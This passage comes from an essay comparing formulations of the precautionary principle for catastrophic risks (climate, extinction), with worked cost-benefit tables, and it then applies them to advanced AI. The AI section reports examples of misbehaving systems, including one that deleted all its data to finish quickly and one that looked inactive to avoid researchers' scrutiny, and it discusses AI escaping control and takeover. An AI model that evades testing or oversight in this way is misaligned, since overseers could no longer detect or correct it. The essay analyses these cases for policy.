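Resnik's approach still requires officials to compare probabilities, though that is much easier than estimating them. Officials can test the evidence by checking whether scientists have found a mechanism for a disaster, without putting a number on its probability. But good evidence for a mechanism is also a reason to think the disaster more likely than one that somebody made up.

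Giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe can cause problems even when officials only have to compare how likely their options are to cause one. Stewart examines a rule, based on Peterson's work, under which officials must choose whichever of two options is less likely to cause a catastrophe. If one option is riskier by even one in a trillion, they must reject it, however large its benefits. If the two are equally risky, either is acceptable. Stewart proves that this rule conflicts with the modest idea that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely.

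Suppose two policies have the same one in a million chance of causing extinction. If extinction doesn't occur, the first will probably lead to a recession and the second to prosperity. The second is clearly better, but the rule treats both as acceptable. Stewart acknowledges that a defender could use the other consequences to break ties. But that wouldn't help if the two risks differed by one in a trillion. Officials could ignore that difference only if the rule also had a floor for differences in risk.

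### When the expected loss has no limit

The budget in an expected-value test shrinks as the probability falls, assuming the loss stays the same. But if worse and worse outcomes are possible, the loss may grow as fast as the probability shrinks.

In the fat-tailed example, disasters killing 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million people each add 10 expected deaths. If each further hundredfold increase in the death toll also adds 10 expected deaths, and there is no largest disaster, the total is infinite.

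Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" of 2009 shows how this could happen in an economic model of climate change. Deaths can't exceed the population. But an extra dollar matters more to people as they get poorer, and in a formula economists commonly use, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In one standard version, falling to a hundredth of today's consumption is 11 times as bad as falling to a tenth. If the tail is fat enough, meaning that the probability of such outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse, the expected loss is infinite.

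Weitzman argues that the tail is fat because people can't learn much about rare extremes from limited data. As Farber puts it, estimation errors "fatten up the tail", even if the true distribution has a thin one. This could happen if, for example, eventual warming followed a bell curve centered on 3 degrees but scientists didn't know how wide the curve was.

| Standard deviation of the curve | Chance of more than 10 degrees |
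|---|---|
| 1 degree | About 1 in 800 billion |
| 2 degrees | About 1 in 4,300 |
| 3 degrees | About 1 in 100 |
| Either 1 or 3 degrees, equally likely | About 1 in 200 |

Someone who used the middle figure of 2 degrees would underestimate the chance of extreme warming by a factor of about 21. The loss in this invented example is still finite, because the curve can't be wider than 3 degrees. Weitzman's model sets no upper limit on the width, which makes the tail fat enough to produce an infinite loss.

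William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, one of which is that welfare can fall without limit. If extinction is the worst outcome and the loss from it is finite, the expected loss is finite too.

Nordhaus also thought Weitzman had exaggerated the danger. As Rendall explains, Nordhaus argued that a climate catastrophe would require three improbable things: a climate extremely sensitive to emissions, extremely high damage from the warming, and governments and scientists who ignore the warning signs. If each had an independent chance of 1 in 10, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. But governments that respond late can't easily remove the gases already in the atmosphere, so their response is a less reliable safeguard than it seems.

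Nordhaus objected more generally that people who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about infinitely bad outcomes and might start wars to prevent barely visible shifts of power in the distant future.

Weitzman answered with a story about two advisers. One says you don't need full fire insurance because so few houses like yours burn down, and the other says you do. If they seem equally credible, you shouldn't toss a coin, because you would lose much more by wrongly ignoring the second adviser. Rendall adds figures. Suppose the first adviser puts the annual chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and the second puts it at 1 in 1,000. The policy costs $200 a year and pays $500,000 if the house burns down. If you think there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is right and a 40% chance that the second is, the combined chance of a fire is 0.046%. The policy then pays an average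 of $230 a year, which is more than it costs, so you should buy it even though you think the first adviser is probably right.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to plan only for the most probable theory, but it works because the loss is finite. If you thought the second adviser had less than a one in three chance of being right, the policy would not be worth its price. If the loss were infinite, you would have to follow his advice however little you believed him.

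An infinite loss would also bring back Manson's objection. If high emissions and emission cuts both have some chance of causing an infinitely bad outcome, both have an infinite expected loss, and officials can't say which is worse. So an exception based on expected value needs either a probability floor or a ceiling on the loss. Posner's $600 trillion is such a ceiling. Where the tail is fat, the choice of ceiling may affect the result more than any evidence about the hazard does.

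### Credible threats and Pascal's wager

*Decision theory and the doom scenario of climate catastrophe* (2016), a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, calls Weitzman's theorem a mathematical version of Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they doubt that he exists, because the possible reward is infinite and they give up little by trying.

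Philosophers have two well-known objections to the wager. One is that another god might punish people for believing in Pascal's. Manson's nuclear war example is a version of this objection. The other, which Rendall takes from Alan Hájek, is that every action has some chance of leading to belief. Someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger might still end up believing, so going out for a hamburger also has infinite expected value.

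Some defenders of precaution accept the comparison with Pascal. In the abstract of *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller promises arguments "parallel to those of Pascal and [William] James". These are meant to show that people have prudential reasons for precaution even if the models that predict disaster don't convince them.

Rendall thinks Weitzman was also making a Pascalian wager, but one that avoids the usual objections. The loss from a ruined planet would be enormous but finite, so probabilities still matter. Manson's war counts for much less than runaway warming because it is much less likely. Rendall also doubts that Weitzman meant his infinite loss literally.

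Evidence about causes also separates a credible threat from an invented one. For most actions, people have no more reason to think that acting will end the world than that not acting will, so the two remote possibilities roughly cancel out. With climate change, however, scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have good evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous. The philosopher Hans Jonas made a similar distinction, giving priority to well-grounded possibilities of disaster over "mere fearful fantasies".

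Critics of Jonas object that always giving more weight to pessimistic forecasts will distort people's beliefs about the world. Rendall answers that people can act on a theory without believing it. In one of his examples, a doctor could treat a patient's acne with a drug that has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The doctor can believe that the drug would work and still refuse to prescribe it.

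These replies work well for threats backed by good evidence, but they don't settle what to do when disaster is only very slightly more likely than rescue. Rendall adapts an example from Elster, in which television broadcasts might attract visitors from space who could either save the Earth or destroy it. Suppose someone has a hunch that destruction is more likely than rescue by one in a quadrillion. If extinction is valued at $600 trillion, avoiding that risk is worth 60 cents, too little to justify stopping the broadcasts. But if officials count the 100 quadrillion future people in Adrian Kent's estimate at $50,000 each, avoiding it is worth $5 million. An expected-value test would then require a substantial payment on a hunch, unless the critic also demanded evidence, as Sunstein does for the most expensive precautions.

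Rendall doesn't think officials should dismiss even the aliens out of hand. He notes that the physicist Arthur Compton took seriously a chance of about three in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Rendall wants to reserve the strictest precautions for a few threats, such as climate change and nuclear war. But he admits that new technology will probably add to them, and he thinks extreme caution would then be the right response. For a critic like Wildavsky, a narrow exception would be supposed to prevent extreme caution from spreading in this way.

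## The conditions compared on five test hazards

The critics' exceptions differ in other ways besides the probability floor. In the table below, "required" means a precaution fails the test unless the condition is met, and "relevant" means the condition counts for or against the precaution. "Absent" means the test omits the condition by design, and "silent" means the wording doesn't mention it.

| Wording | Severity | Probability | Knowledge | Irreversibility | Cost | Decision rule |
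|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein 2005 | Required: catastrophic | Absent | Required: no assignable probability | Silent | Silent | Maximin |
| Sunstein 2006 | Required: hundreds of thousands of deaths | Relevant | Relevant: decides which rule applies | Absent: has its own principle | Relevant | Spend up to the expected loss or somewhat more; maximin if the probability is unknown |
| Sunstein 2020 | Required: very bad worst case | Relevant | Relevant | Silent | Relevant | Eliminate the worst case under any of four conditions |
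| Sunstein 2024 | Required: much worse than the alternative's worst case | Absent | Required: unknown, or only a range | Silent | Relevant | Maximin, if the losses aren't extreme |
| Posner | Relevant | Required: at least a guess | Relevant | Absent | Required: below the expected loss | Expected value, with a discount on extra consumption in rich countries |
| Wiener | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant: could people learn from a first disaster? | Relevant | Relevant: includes new risks | Expected value plus a premium |
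| Graham | Relevant | Required: may be subjective | Relevant: may favor research | Absent: option value covers it | Relevant | Go ahead, research or avoid, by expected value |
| Wildavsky | Required | Silent | Relevant | Required: no recovery | Relevant: must save more lives than it takes | Anticipate the danger |
| Goklany | Relevant | Relevant | Silent | Relevant | Relevant: as a rival threat | Deal with the higher-ranking threat |
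| Thierer 2016, all five conditions | Required | Required: high | Silent | Required | Required: cost-benefit analysis | At least a light version of the precautionary principle |
| Thierer 2022, "or" read literally | Relevant | Relevant | Silent | Relevant | Silent | The strictest controls |

Thierer also lists tangibility and immediacy, and Goklany gives some weight to immediacy. The table leaves out Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which justifies precautions that allow time to learn, because nobody learns anything by waiting in the tests that follow.

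### The hazards and the results

A test that counts cost can't give an answer without a price, so three of the prices below are invented.

1. **Rare disaster.** There is a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The precaution costs $1 billion, and the survivors of a disaster could rebuild.
2. **Yearly extinction risk.** The chance of extinction is one in ten million a year. The precaution costs $500 million a year.
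3. **Extinction risk within a range.** The chance is somewhere between 1% and 10%. The precaution costs 0.1% of a year's world output, or $120 billion if world output is $120 trillion.
4. **Unknown extinction risk, cheap precaution.** Nobody can assign a probability. The precaution costs $1 billion.
5. **Unknown extinction risk, ruinous precaution.** The danger is the same, but the precaution permanently halves living standards, at a cost of about $60 trillion a year.

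Each precaution removes its danger completely, and the first four create no new dangers apart from any caused by the spending itself. Every disaster could happen at any time. The calculations use Posner's figure of six billion for the world population.

| Wording | Rare disaster | Yearly extinction risk | Risk within a range | Unknown risk, cheap | Unknown risk, ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
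| Sunstein 2005 | No | No | Undetermined | Yes | Yes |
| Sunstein 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sunstein 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| Sunstein 2024 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| Posner | Undetermined | No | Yes | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Wiener | Undetermined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| Graham | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Wildavsky | Undetermined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
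| Goklany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Thierer 2016 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thierer 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means the wording allows the precaution. Sunstein's 2005 and 2024 wordings get a "no" for the rare disaster and the yearly risk only because they cover hazards whose probabilities are unknown. He would approve both precautions on ordinary cost-benefit grounds.

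### When officials can calculate

Sunstein, Wiener and Posner put different values on a life, so they reach different limits on spending.

| | Rare disaster | Yearly extinction risk, per year | Risk within a range, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 200 | 600 | 60 million |
| Sunstein, $6 million a life | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $360 trillion |
| Wiener, $1.5 million a life | $300 million | $900 million | $90 trillion |
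| Posner, value varies | $10 million to $1.4 billion | $60 million | $120 trillion |
| **Price of the precaution** | **$1 billion** | **$500 million** | **$120 billion** |

The rare disaster has exactly the probability at which Posner changes the value he puts on a life. Below about one in a million he uses $50,000, which gives an expected loss of $10 million. Above it he uses $2 million for victims around the world, which gives $400 million, or $7 million for Americans, which gives $1.4 billion. Only the last figure covers the cost, so his answer depends on where the victims live and on a tiny difference in the probability. Wiener's expected loss is also less than the cost, but he would add a premium for risk aversion. The premium would have to more than triple the expected loss to cover the cost, and he doesn't say how large it may be.

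Posner rejects the precaution against the yearly risk because it would cost $500 million, more than eight times his expected loss. But he offers his value for extinction only as a lower bound. Multiplying that value by 40 to 100, as Parson suggests, raises the expected loss to between $2.4 billion and $6 billion a year, which would justify the precaution.

By Posner's figures, ten years of spending on the precaution has a present value of about $4.3 billion, compared with about $500 million for the expected loss over the same period. It would be easy to conclude by mistake that the precaution breaks even, because the ten-year loss is about the same as one year's spending. Officials have to compare annual costs with annual losses, as Posner does for tsunamis.

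For the danger with a probability between 1% and 10%, the precaution is worth its cost even at 1% if extinction would cost more than $12 trillion, a tenth of a year's world output. That comes to $2,000 a life, far less than any value of a life used in the table, so the uncertainty within the range doesn't change the decision. Sunstein would call this a breakeven analysis, and it justifies the precaution without any exception for catastrophe.

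The economist Charles Jones's recent estimates for the risk from AI are much higher than 0.1%. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, reports that some of Jones's calculations justify spending 1% of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing. Jones's baseline calculation gives more than 8%. Leigh also repeats Jones's comparison with covid-19, when limiting deaths cost around 4% of GDP. A real policy would be harder to justify than the precaution in this test, because the test's precaution is certain to work.

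Graham doesn't put a value on a life in the wordings compared here. If a life is valued at Sunstein's $6 million, all three precautions pass Graham's decision analysis. His preference for research doesn't change that result, because we would learn nothing by waiting.

Goklany compares the danger with the harm that the precaution causes. Disputed estimates suggest that regulation causes one death for every $7 million to $50 million it costs. At those rates, the $1 billion precaution would kill 20 to 143 people and save 200 on average, while the $500 million precaution would kill 10 to 71 people a year and save 600. The danger ranks higher on expected value in both cases. The deaths caused by the spending are more certain, but the expected values already account for that.

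Wildavsky's exception covers extinction at any probability, but it doesn't cover the rare disaster, because the survivors could rebuild. He would then want to know how many people better hospitals and laboratories could save, which the test doesn't specify.

### When nobody can give a probability

Without a probability for the hazard, the answer under Sunstein's 2005 wording changes from "undetermined" to "yes". The answers under Posner's, Graham's and Goklany's wordings change from "yes" to "undetermined", although the precaution now costs much less.

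Sunstein gives a similar example, in which a technology brings $900 million of benefits and nobody can assign probabilities to a wide range of exceptionally serious harms. He says breakeven analysis can't settle this case. Maximin settles it in favor of giving up the technology, because losing $900 million is better than any of those harms. The same reasoning supports the $1 billion precaution against extinction under all four of his wordings.

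Posner would need to know only whether the chance of extinction is above or below one in a million. Just below that point, his expected loss is about $600 million and the precaution fails. Just above it, the expected loss jumps to $12 billion because he values each life at $2 million, and the precaution passes. Judging whether the chance is above or below that point is much easier than naming a probability, but nobody can do even that under pure Knightian uncertainty.

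His inverse method doesn't help either, because officials still need some idea of the actual probability to compare with the implied one. And if a government spends nothing on a danger, the method gives an implied probability of zero, as Parson notes about the collider. That zero only reflects what the government has spent so far, so it doesn't help officials decide whether to start spending.

In Graham's model, with a life valued at $6 million, any subjective probability above 1 in 36 million would justify the $1 billion precaution. An official has to guess a probability to get an answer from the model, but almost any guess would justify the precaution.

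Wiener can approve the cheap precaution without a probability, because it is a risk-superior move that the government can easily afford.

New evidence can therefore make precaution harder to justify for one critic and easier for another. Suppose scientists learn that the unknown danger has at most a one in a billion chance of happening. The expected loss is then at most six deaths, or $36 million at Sunstein's value per life. His 2006 principle would reject the $1 billion precaution that it had approved when the probability was unknown. If scientists instead found a chance of at least 1%, Posner's test would go from "undetermined" to "yes".

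Each approach has a drawback. Sunstein may approve a precaution simply because nobody has studied the danger, which gives its supporters little reason to pay for research. Posner may leave a serious danger alone because nobody can measure it. Leigh's lecture accepts that missing probabilities make expected value harder to use, but argues that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would leave economists without a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss. That is a good reason to calculate breakeven points, but economists would still lack a probability to compare them with.

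### Conditions that must all hold

Thierer's two wordings use nearly the same adjectives but give opposite results for all five hazards. The 2016 wording, read strictly, requires every condition to be met, so none of the hazards qualifies for the exception, because none is highly probable. The 2022 wording requires only one condition, so all five qualify because they are catastrophic. If he instead wants officials to weigh the conditions, as seems more likely, all five results are undetermined because he gives no weights.

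Adding conditions makes the strict test, which requires all of them, harder to meet, and the literal "or", which requires only one, easier to meet. Suppose half of all serious hazards meet each of five conditions, and meeting one doesn't affect the chance of meeting another. Only 1 hazard in 32 would meet all five, but 31 in 32 would meet at least one.

Most of the other critics weigh their conditions together, so a hazard that meets one strongly can make up for meeting another weakly. The yearly extinction risk is one-tenth as likely as the rare disaster but would kill thirty times as many people. Its expected deaths are therefore three times as high, and so are Sunstein's and Wiener's spending limits. Under Thierer's strict test, the lower probability can only count against the precaution, however many people are in danger.

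Joint conditions have the advantage that officials can check them one at a time, and a critic who doubts one condition can stop the restriction without arguing about the rest. Weighing allows for sensible trade-offs, but officials who want a particular result can often find weights that produce it. Posner's multiplication leaves less room for this than Goklany's list because it fixes how probability and severity combine, although Posner still chooses the numbers.

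Rawls's argument for maximin weakens gradually as his three conditions fade. Sunstein treats his three conditions of 2024 the same way, adding that cases that don't fully meet them will be harder but may still leave room for the rule. The four conditions in his 2020 article are alternatives, so a danger with a known probability can qualify through expected value, and one with an unknown probability can qualify through uncertainty. The 2020 wording therefore covers four of the five test hazards, while the 2024 wording covers only two.

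### Why cost matters more than severity here

The last two tests involve the same danger and differ only in the price of the precaution. Raising the price changes five of the eleven results.

Severity has a smaller effect. If the unknown danger would kill 500,000 people instead of six billion, and the survivors could recover, the $1 billion precaution would get the same result under ten of the eleven wordings. Only the result under Wildavsky's would change, from "yes" to "undetermined". Once a disaster passes Sunstein's threshold, even thousands of times as many deaths don't affect whether it qualifies. Severity has so little effect partly because of the hazards chosen for the test. A danger that might kill 500 people would fall below Sunstein's threshold, and severity would then matter a great deal.

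Sunstein's wordings lead to different conclusions about halving living standards. Officials who follow maximin as he recommended it in 2005 would accept the poverty, because extinction is worse. In 2006 he wanted a demonstrable probability before a society made that sacrifice, and nobody has one for this hazard. In 2020 and 2024 he warned against very large losses but didn't rule them out, and he ended the 2024 essay by tolerating too many precautions.

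The cost is also a problem for Posner. At a 3% discount rate, losing $60 trillion a year forever has a present value of $2 quadrillion, more than three times his $600 trillion for extinction. By these figures, a precaution that left everyone alive but poorer would cost more than extinction. This can't be right if life at half the present standard is still worth living. In the standard economic framework that Leigh's lecture uses, extinction removes all future consumption, so losing half of it can't be worse. At $2 million a life, extinction costs $12 quadrillion and the precaution breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 6. Posner would use that higher value for any chance above one in a million, so his answer depends on a probability that nobody knows.

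Wiener and Wildavsky have to consider how many people the precaution would kill. Based on estimates of deaths per dollar, losing $60 trillion a year would kill between 1.2 million and 8.6 million people a year, or between 60 million and about 430 million over fifty years. The precaution would save more people than it killed only if the chance of extinction in that time exceeded a threshold somewhere between 1% and 7%. This calculation is very crude because the estimates come from much smaller costs, but it shows why a precaution this expensive is no longer obviously the safe choice.

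Officials would rarely face such a stark choice. Sunstein notes that precautions may have diminishing returns or rising costs, which is a reason not to do everything possible. If a tenth of the sacrifice removed nine tenths of the danger, officials could take that part of the precaution first and then decide whether the rest was worth it. The smaller step might pass tests that the full precaution fails.

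### Why the wordings have no single order

One wording is looser than another if it allows every precaution the other allows and at least one more. By this standard, Thierer's 2016 test is the strictest and his 2022 test, taken literally, is the loosest. Most of the wordings between them can't be ranked in a single order.

Of Sunstein's two principles, only the 2006 one allows the precaution against the rare disaster, because it covers known probabilities. Only the 2005 one allows the ruinous precaution, because it has no limit on cost, so neither principle is looser overall. Graham and Wildavsky each allow three precautions, but not the same three. Graham's approach gives a clear answer for the rare disaster, where the probability is known, and Wildavsky's gives one for the unknown danger, where it isn't.

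Counting the yeses wouldn't produce a fair ranking either. If the tests included more dangers with known probabilities, Graham and Goklany would rank higher. With more unknown dangers and cheap precautions, Sunstein's 2005 wording would overtake them. The answers also depend on what the precautions cost. If the precaution against the yearly extinction risk cost $50 million instead of $500 million, Posner would approve it too. At $2 billion, Wiener would approve it only with a premium that more than doubled the expected loss.

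## Which formulations advanced AI satisfies

The five test hazards had fixed descriptions, but with advanced AI, people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether anyone can estimate that likelihood, and what a precaution would cost. Posner and Sunstein have both written about AI, but neither supplied everything needed to apply his own test.

### Posner and Sunstein on AI

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner listed AI among possible scientific accidents, along with particle accelerators and nanotechnology, and thought that slowing technology down might be the right response to such risks. He expected robots more intelligent than people within "decades, not centuries". He wrote that they might have as little use for us as we have for chimpanzees, and that they wouldn't have to be conscious to be destructive. The main passages appear in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a post by MIRI, a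 research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

He still left AI out of the four dangers he analyzed in detail because he considered it a problem for later generations. More than twenty years have passed, so by his own timetable that reason is much weaker. But his method needs a probability to calculate an expected loss, and none of the passages MIRI quotes contains one.

MIRI points out that Posner also feared something slightly different from what later writers fear. He imagined machines that become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two influential writers on AI risk, think that a powerful AI with almost any goal would have a reason to use all available resources, including those that people need to live. Signs of self-awareness would therefore be evidence of the danger Posner feared, but a system that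 pursues a badly chosen goal is already a small example of the problem Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, even if it has no inner life.

Sunstein is more concerned with what anyone can know. In the 2024 essay he asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm in the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Nobody can answer by counting past cases, and he doesn't see what else an answer could rest on. He also distrusts the argument that AI will be harmless because earlier inventions didn't cause horrific harm. That argument is an example of the habits that Keynes thought liable to collapse, and Thierer makes a similar one with his history of fears that faded.

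Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He considers strong protective measures reasonable only for catastrophes where it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He doesn't explain what would make waiting imprudent with AI, so a government that accepted his essay would still have to work that out.

### Severity and irreversibility

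Human extinction passes every critic's severity threshold, including Posner's. Whether the harm AI systems have already done passes is a separate question. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024), an article for the legal site Lawfare, gives several examples of systems that didn't do what people wanted. ChatGPT sometimes insulted or threatened its users. A system trained to sort data quickly deleted all of it because that was quickest. Another learned to look inactive so that researchers wouldn't examine it.

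None of this comes close to hundreds of thousands of deaths. Even a much more serious incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's computers, would show only that a system can act against the wishes of the people who run it. Most accounts of how AI could kill everyone include that as one step.

For the final step, Tokson compares advanced AI with a more capable species. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate, and invasive animals have wiped out native ones. These cases support the claim that a more capable species can destroy a weaker one. They are poor evidence of how often that happens, because a thousand times a very low rate may still be low for any one species. Unlike the species that died out, humans would also have designed what displaced them.

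Extinction is irreversible, but Wiener and Wildavsky care about whether people would survive the first serious mistake and learn from it. People have survived all of AI's mistakes so far, and engineers can study each one. This supports trial and error as long as today's failures resemble those of a much more capable system. The system that learned to look inactive is a reason to doubt this, because a test is of little use if the system behaves differently when it isn't being tested. In Graham's model, unreliable tests make it much easier to justify avoiding the activity altogether.

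### Probability

In 2024 Tokson cited a recent survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more. For a population of six billion, a 10% chance means 600 million expected deaths. If officials could rely on this figure, the danger would meet any minimum probability requirement except Thierer's, which is that the harm be highly probable.

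Tokson gives no date for the figure. A 10% chance spread evenly over a century would be about 0.1% a year, and over twenty years about 0.5%. He also calls the figure the experts' best guess, not a calculation.

Tokson's article replies to AI Snake Oil, a publication by computer scientists who are skeptical of many claims about AI. They argue that extinction by AI is so unlike anything in the past that history gives no basis for estimating its probability. They also think the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws.

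To show that experts can estimate the probability of extinction, he divides it into steps that have precedents and multiplies their probabilities. The invented estimates below illustrate the method. Each percentage assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Pessimist | Moderate | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI more capable than people | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Its goals conflict with people's interests | 25% | 5% | 1% |
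| It wipes people out | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| **Extinction** | **10%** | **0.2%** | **0.001%** |

The pessimist and the skeptic used the same method, but their results differ by a factor of 10,000, and nearly all of the difference comes from the last two steps. Tokson's evidence is strongest for the first step, since computers already beat people at chess and Go and score above the human average on many tests. His evidence that AI's goals could conflict with people's interests is the misbehaving systems and the long history of employees and companies that failed to serve the people they worked for. His only evidence for the final step is the comparison with species. His method gives people something definite to argue about, but it doesn't produce a number they would all accept.

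### What officials know

AI is a case of bounded uncertainty if the evidence leaves officials with a range like the one in the table. If Sunstein is right that there is no basis for any number, even that range is a guess, and the uncertainty is Knightian.

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) says officials should use probabilities in both cases. Like Friedman, he thinks every choice implies a probability, so he considers "deep uncertainty" incoherent in practical policymaking.

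Phillips-Robins supports this with the "Dutch book" argument, which is meant to show that people lose money if their probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious AI accident this year and an 80% chance of no accident. She would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is an accident, and 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there isn't. She would then have spent $1.10 to collect $1 whatever happens. She could refuse to bet, but Phillips-Robins answers that an official can't decline to choose a policy, because doing nothing is a policy too.

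This is a good argument for consistency, but officials can be consistent without any evidence. A Dutch book can't be made against an official who gives an accident a 1% chance and no accident a 99% chance, or against one who reverses those numbers. Phillips-Robins says officials should respond to bad estimates by making better ones, but they can do that only if better evidence exists. So his argument doesn't answer the objection from Sunstein that nothing supports a number for AI. The disagreement matters less for Posner's test, which already allows a guess.

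### Immediacy and tangibility

AI's present failures and possible extinction meet nearly opposite parts of Thierer's test.

| Condition | A system deletes a company's data | AI causes human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible | Yes, if actual harm is enough; no, if it must be physical | Yes, if it must be physical; no, if it must already have happened |
| Immediate | Yes | Nobody can give a date |
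| Irreversible | Not if the company has a copy | Yes |
| Catastrophic | No | Yes |
| Highly probable | Possibly | Not at 10% |

Under the strict reading of the 2016 formulation, a single harm from AI has to meet all five conditions. Stolen or deleted data is an immediate harm but not a catastrophic one, so it can't be combined with possible extinction, which isn't immediate, to meet them.

Extinction might count as immediate if the word means "sudden". Posner agreed with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that a computer that matched human intelligence would go on to surpass it. If that happened quickly, people might have very little time between the first clear warning and the disaster. But extinction would still fail the requirement of high probability, because even someone who accepts the 10% figure thinks it probably won't happen.

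### What each measure would cost

A critic can't apply a condition about cost to AI as a whole, because the cost depends on what the government does about it. For example, Sunstein's warning about lost gains is a strong objection to a ban but hardly applies to a safety test.

Suppose advanced AI would bring $1 trillion of benefits a year and a government is considering three measures. Safety tests would cost $10 billion and remove 10% of the danger of extinction. A one-year delay for research would cost $1 trillion in lost benefits and remove 20% of the danger. A permanent ban would remove 90% rather than all of it, because someone might still build the technology abroad or in secret. The benefits lost to a ban would have a present value of about $33 trillion at a 3% discount rate. The table shows how likely extinction must be for each measure to break even, using both of Posner's valuations,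 $50,000 per life for 12 billion people and $2 million per life for six billion.

| Measure | Breakeven if extinction costs $600 trillion | Breakeven if extinction costs $12 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| One-year delay | 1 in 120 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Permanent ban | 1 in 16 | About 1 in 320 |

With the higher value, the skeptic from the earlier table, who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, should accept the tests and reject the delay. The moderate, at 1 in 500, should accept the delay and reject the ban. The pessimist, at 1 in 10, should accept the ban. All three have a reason to support the tests, even though the highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest. With the lower value, the skeptic would reject the tests too.

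Cost-benefit analysis can lead a pessimist who trusts the experts' 10% to support a ban, though critics of the precautionary principle usually present it as the moderate alternative. The result also depends heavily on the size of AI's benefits. If they were $10 trillion a year instead of $1 trillion, a ban would break even only at a probability of about 62% with the lower value for extinction, or 3% with the higher one.

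The benefits may include lives as well as money. Suppose AI would design cures that save a million people a year. A one-year delay would then mean a million more deaths, and removing 20% of the danger would save more lives than that on average only if the chance of extinction were above about 1 in 1,200. Goklany and Wiener would both want to make this comparison and to know whether anyone would learn anything from the year of research.

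### Tokson's case for maximin

Tokson imagines scientists telling an agency that a new technology carries a substantial but unquantifiable risk of enormous harm. He thinks the agency should act anyway, as governments have done with climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, though he admits the uncertainty about AI is greater. He recommends maximin, and says regulation is justified and better than waiting if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. He supported SB 1047, then a proposed California law, as a small step in this direction. It would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models.

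His argument uses the experts' 10% figure in a confusing way. If officials can trust it, they can calculate an expected loss and don't need maximin. Otherwise, it shows at most that the danger is realistic enough to consider, which is Gardiner's requirement for using maximin. The argument works if the figure is used only to show this, but 1% would have shown it just as well.

Tokson's wording of maximin also omits the cost of regulation. Elsewhere in the article, he accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it impedes probably outweigh AI's harms. This puts his position closer to Sunstein's 2024 version than to the 2005 version, which leaves out costs.

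A bigger problem is that the rule doesn't support the safety tests he favors, because extinction is still the worst case after a test. Phillips-Robins makes the same objection about pandemics, where no policy rules out the worst case. For AI, strict maximin might favor a worldwide ban if it were certain to work, but it gives no reason to prefer safety tests to doing nothing. A good reason to prefer them is that they make extinction less likely at a small cost. That reason doesn't require an exact probability, but it does depend on how likely extinction is, which maximin ignores.

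### Phillips-Robins's case for cost-benefit analysis

Phillips-Robins wants agencies to calculate the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risk, estimating where necessary, and then explain in words why the policy makes sense. He applies Sunstein's paralysis objection to AI, which might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity. When he wrote, no US agency had published a cost-benefit analysis of regulating AI that might turn against people.

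He asks for the written explanation because he doesn't fully trust the numbers. In a calculation, a tiny and doubtful chance of preventing extinction can outweigh everything else. But he doesn't want agencies to ignore a danger just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold, so he needs another way to screen out invented disasters.

He answers in part that officials should trust an estimate less the larger it is. Suppose they know from experience that most programs of some kind save or lose about 10 lives, and that the likely error in any new estimate is as large as the estimate. If the programs' effects and the errors both follow a bell curve, an estimate of 10 lives saved should count as 5. An estimate of 100 should count as about 1, and an estimate of 1,000 as only 0.1.

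This is a useful check on exaggerated promises, but it depends on benefits following a bell curve, which makes a program that saves a million people practically impossible. Phillips-Robins himself points out that pandemics, wars and earthquakes have fat tails, so the largest ones dominate the total. If the benefits of preventing catastrophes are also fat-tailed, officials should discount very large claims much less. The check therefore can't show that the danger from AI is negligible, because an official who uses the bell curve has already assumed that nothing so large ever happens.

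Excluding invented stories therefore depends mainly on the written explanation. For AI, an agency might describe how a model could escape control and why the proposed test would detect it. That would rule out many such stories, though officials would still have to decide how convincing an explanation needs to be.

### The guidance now in force

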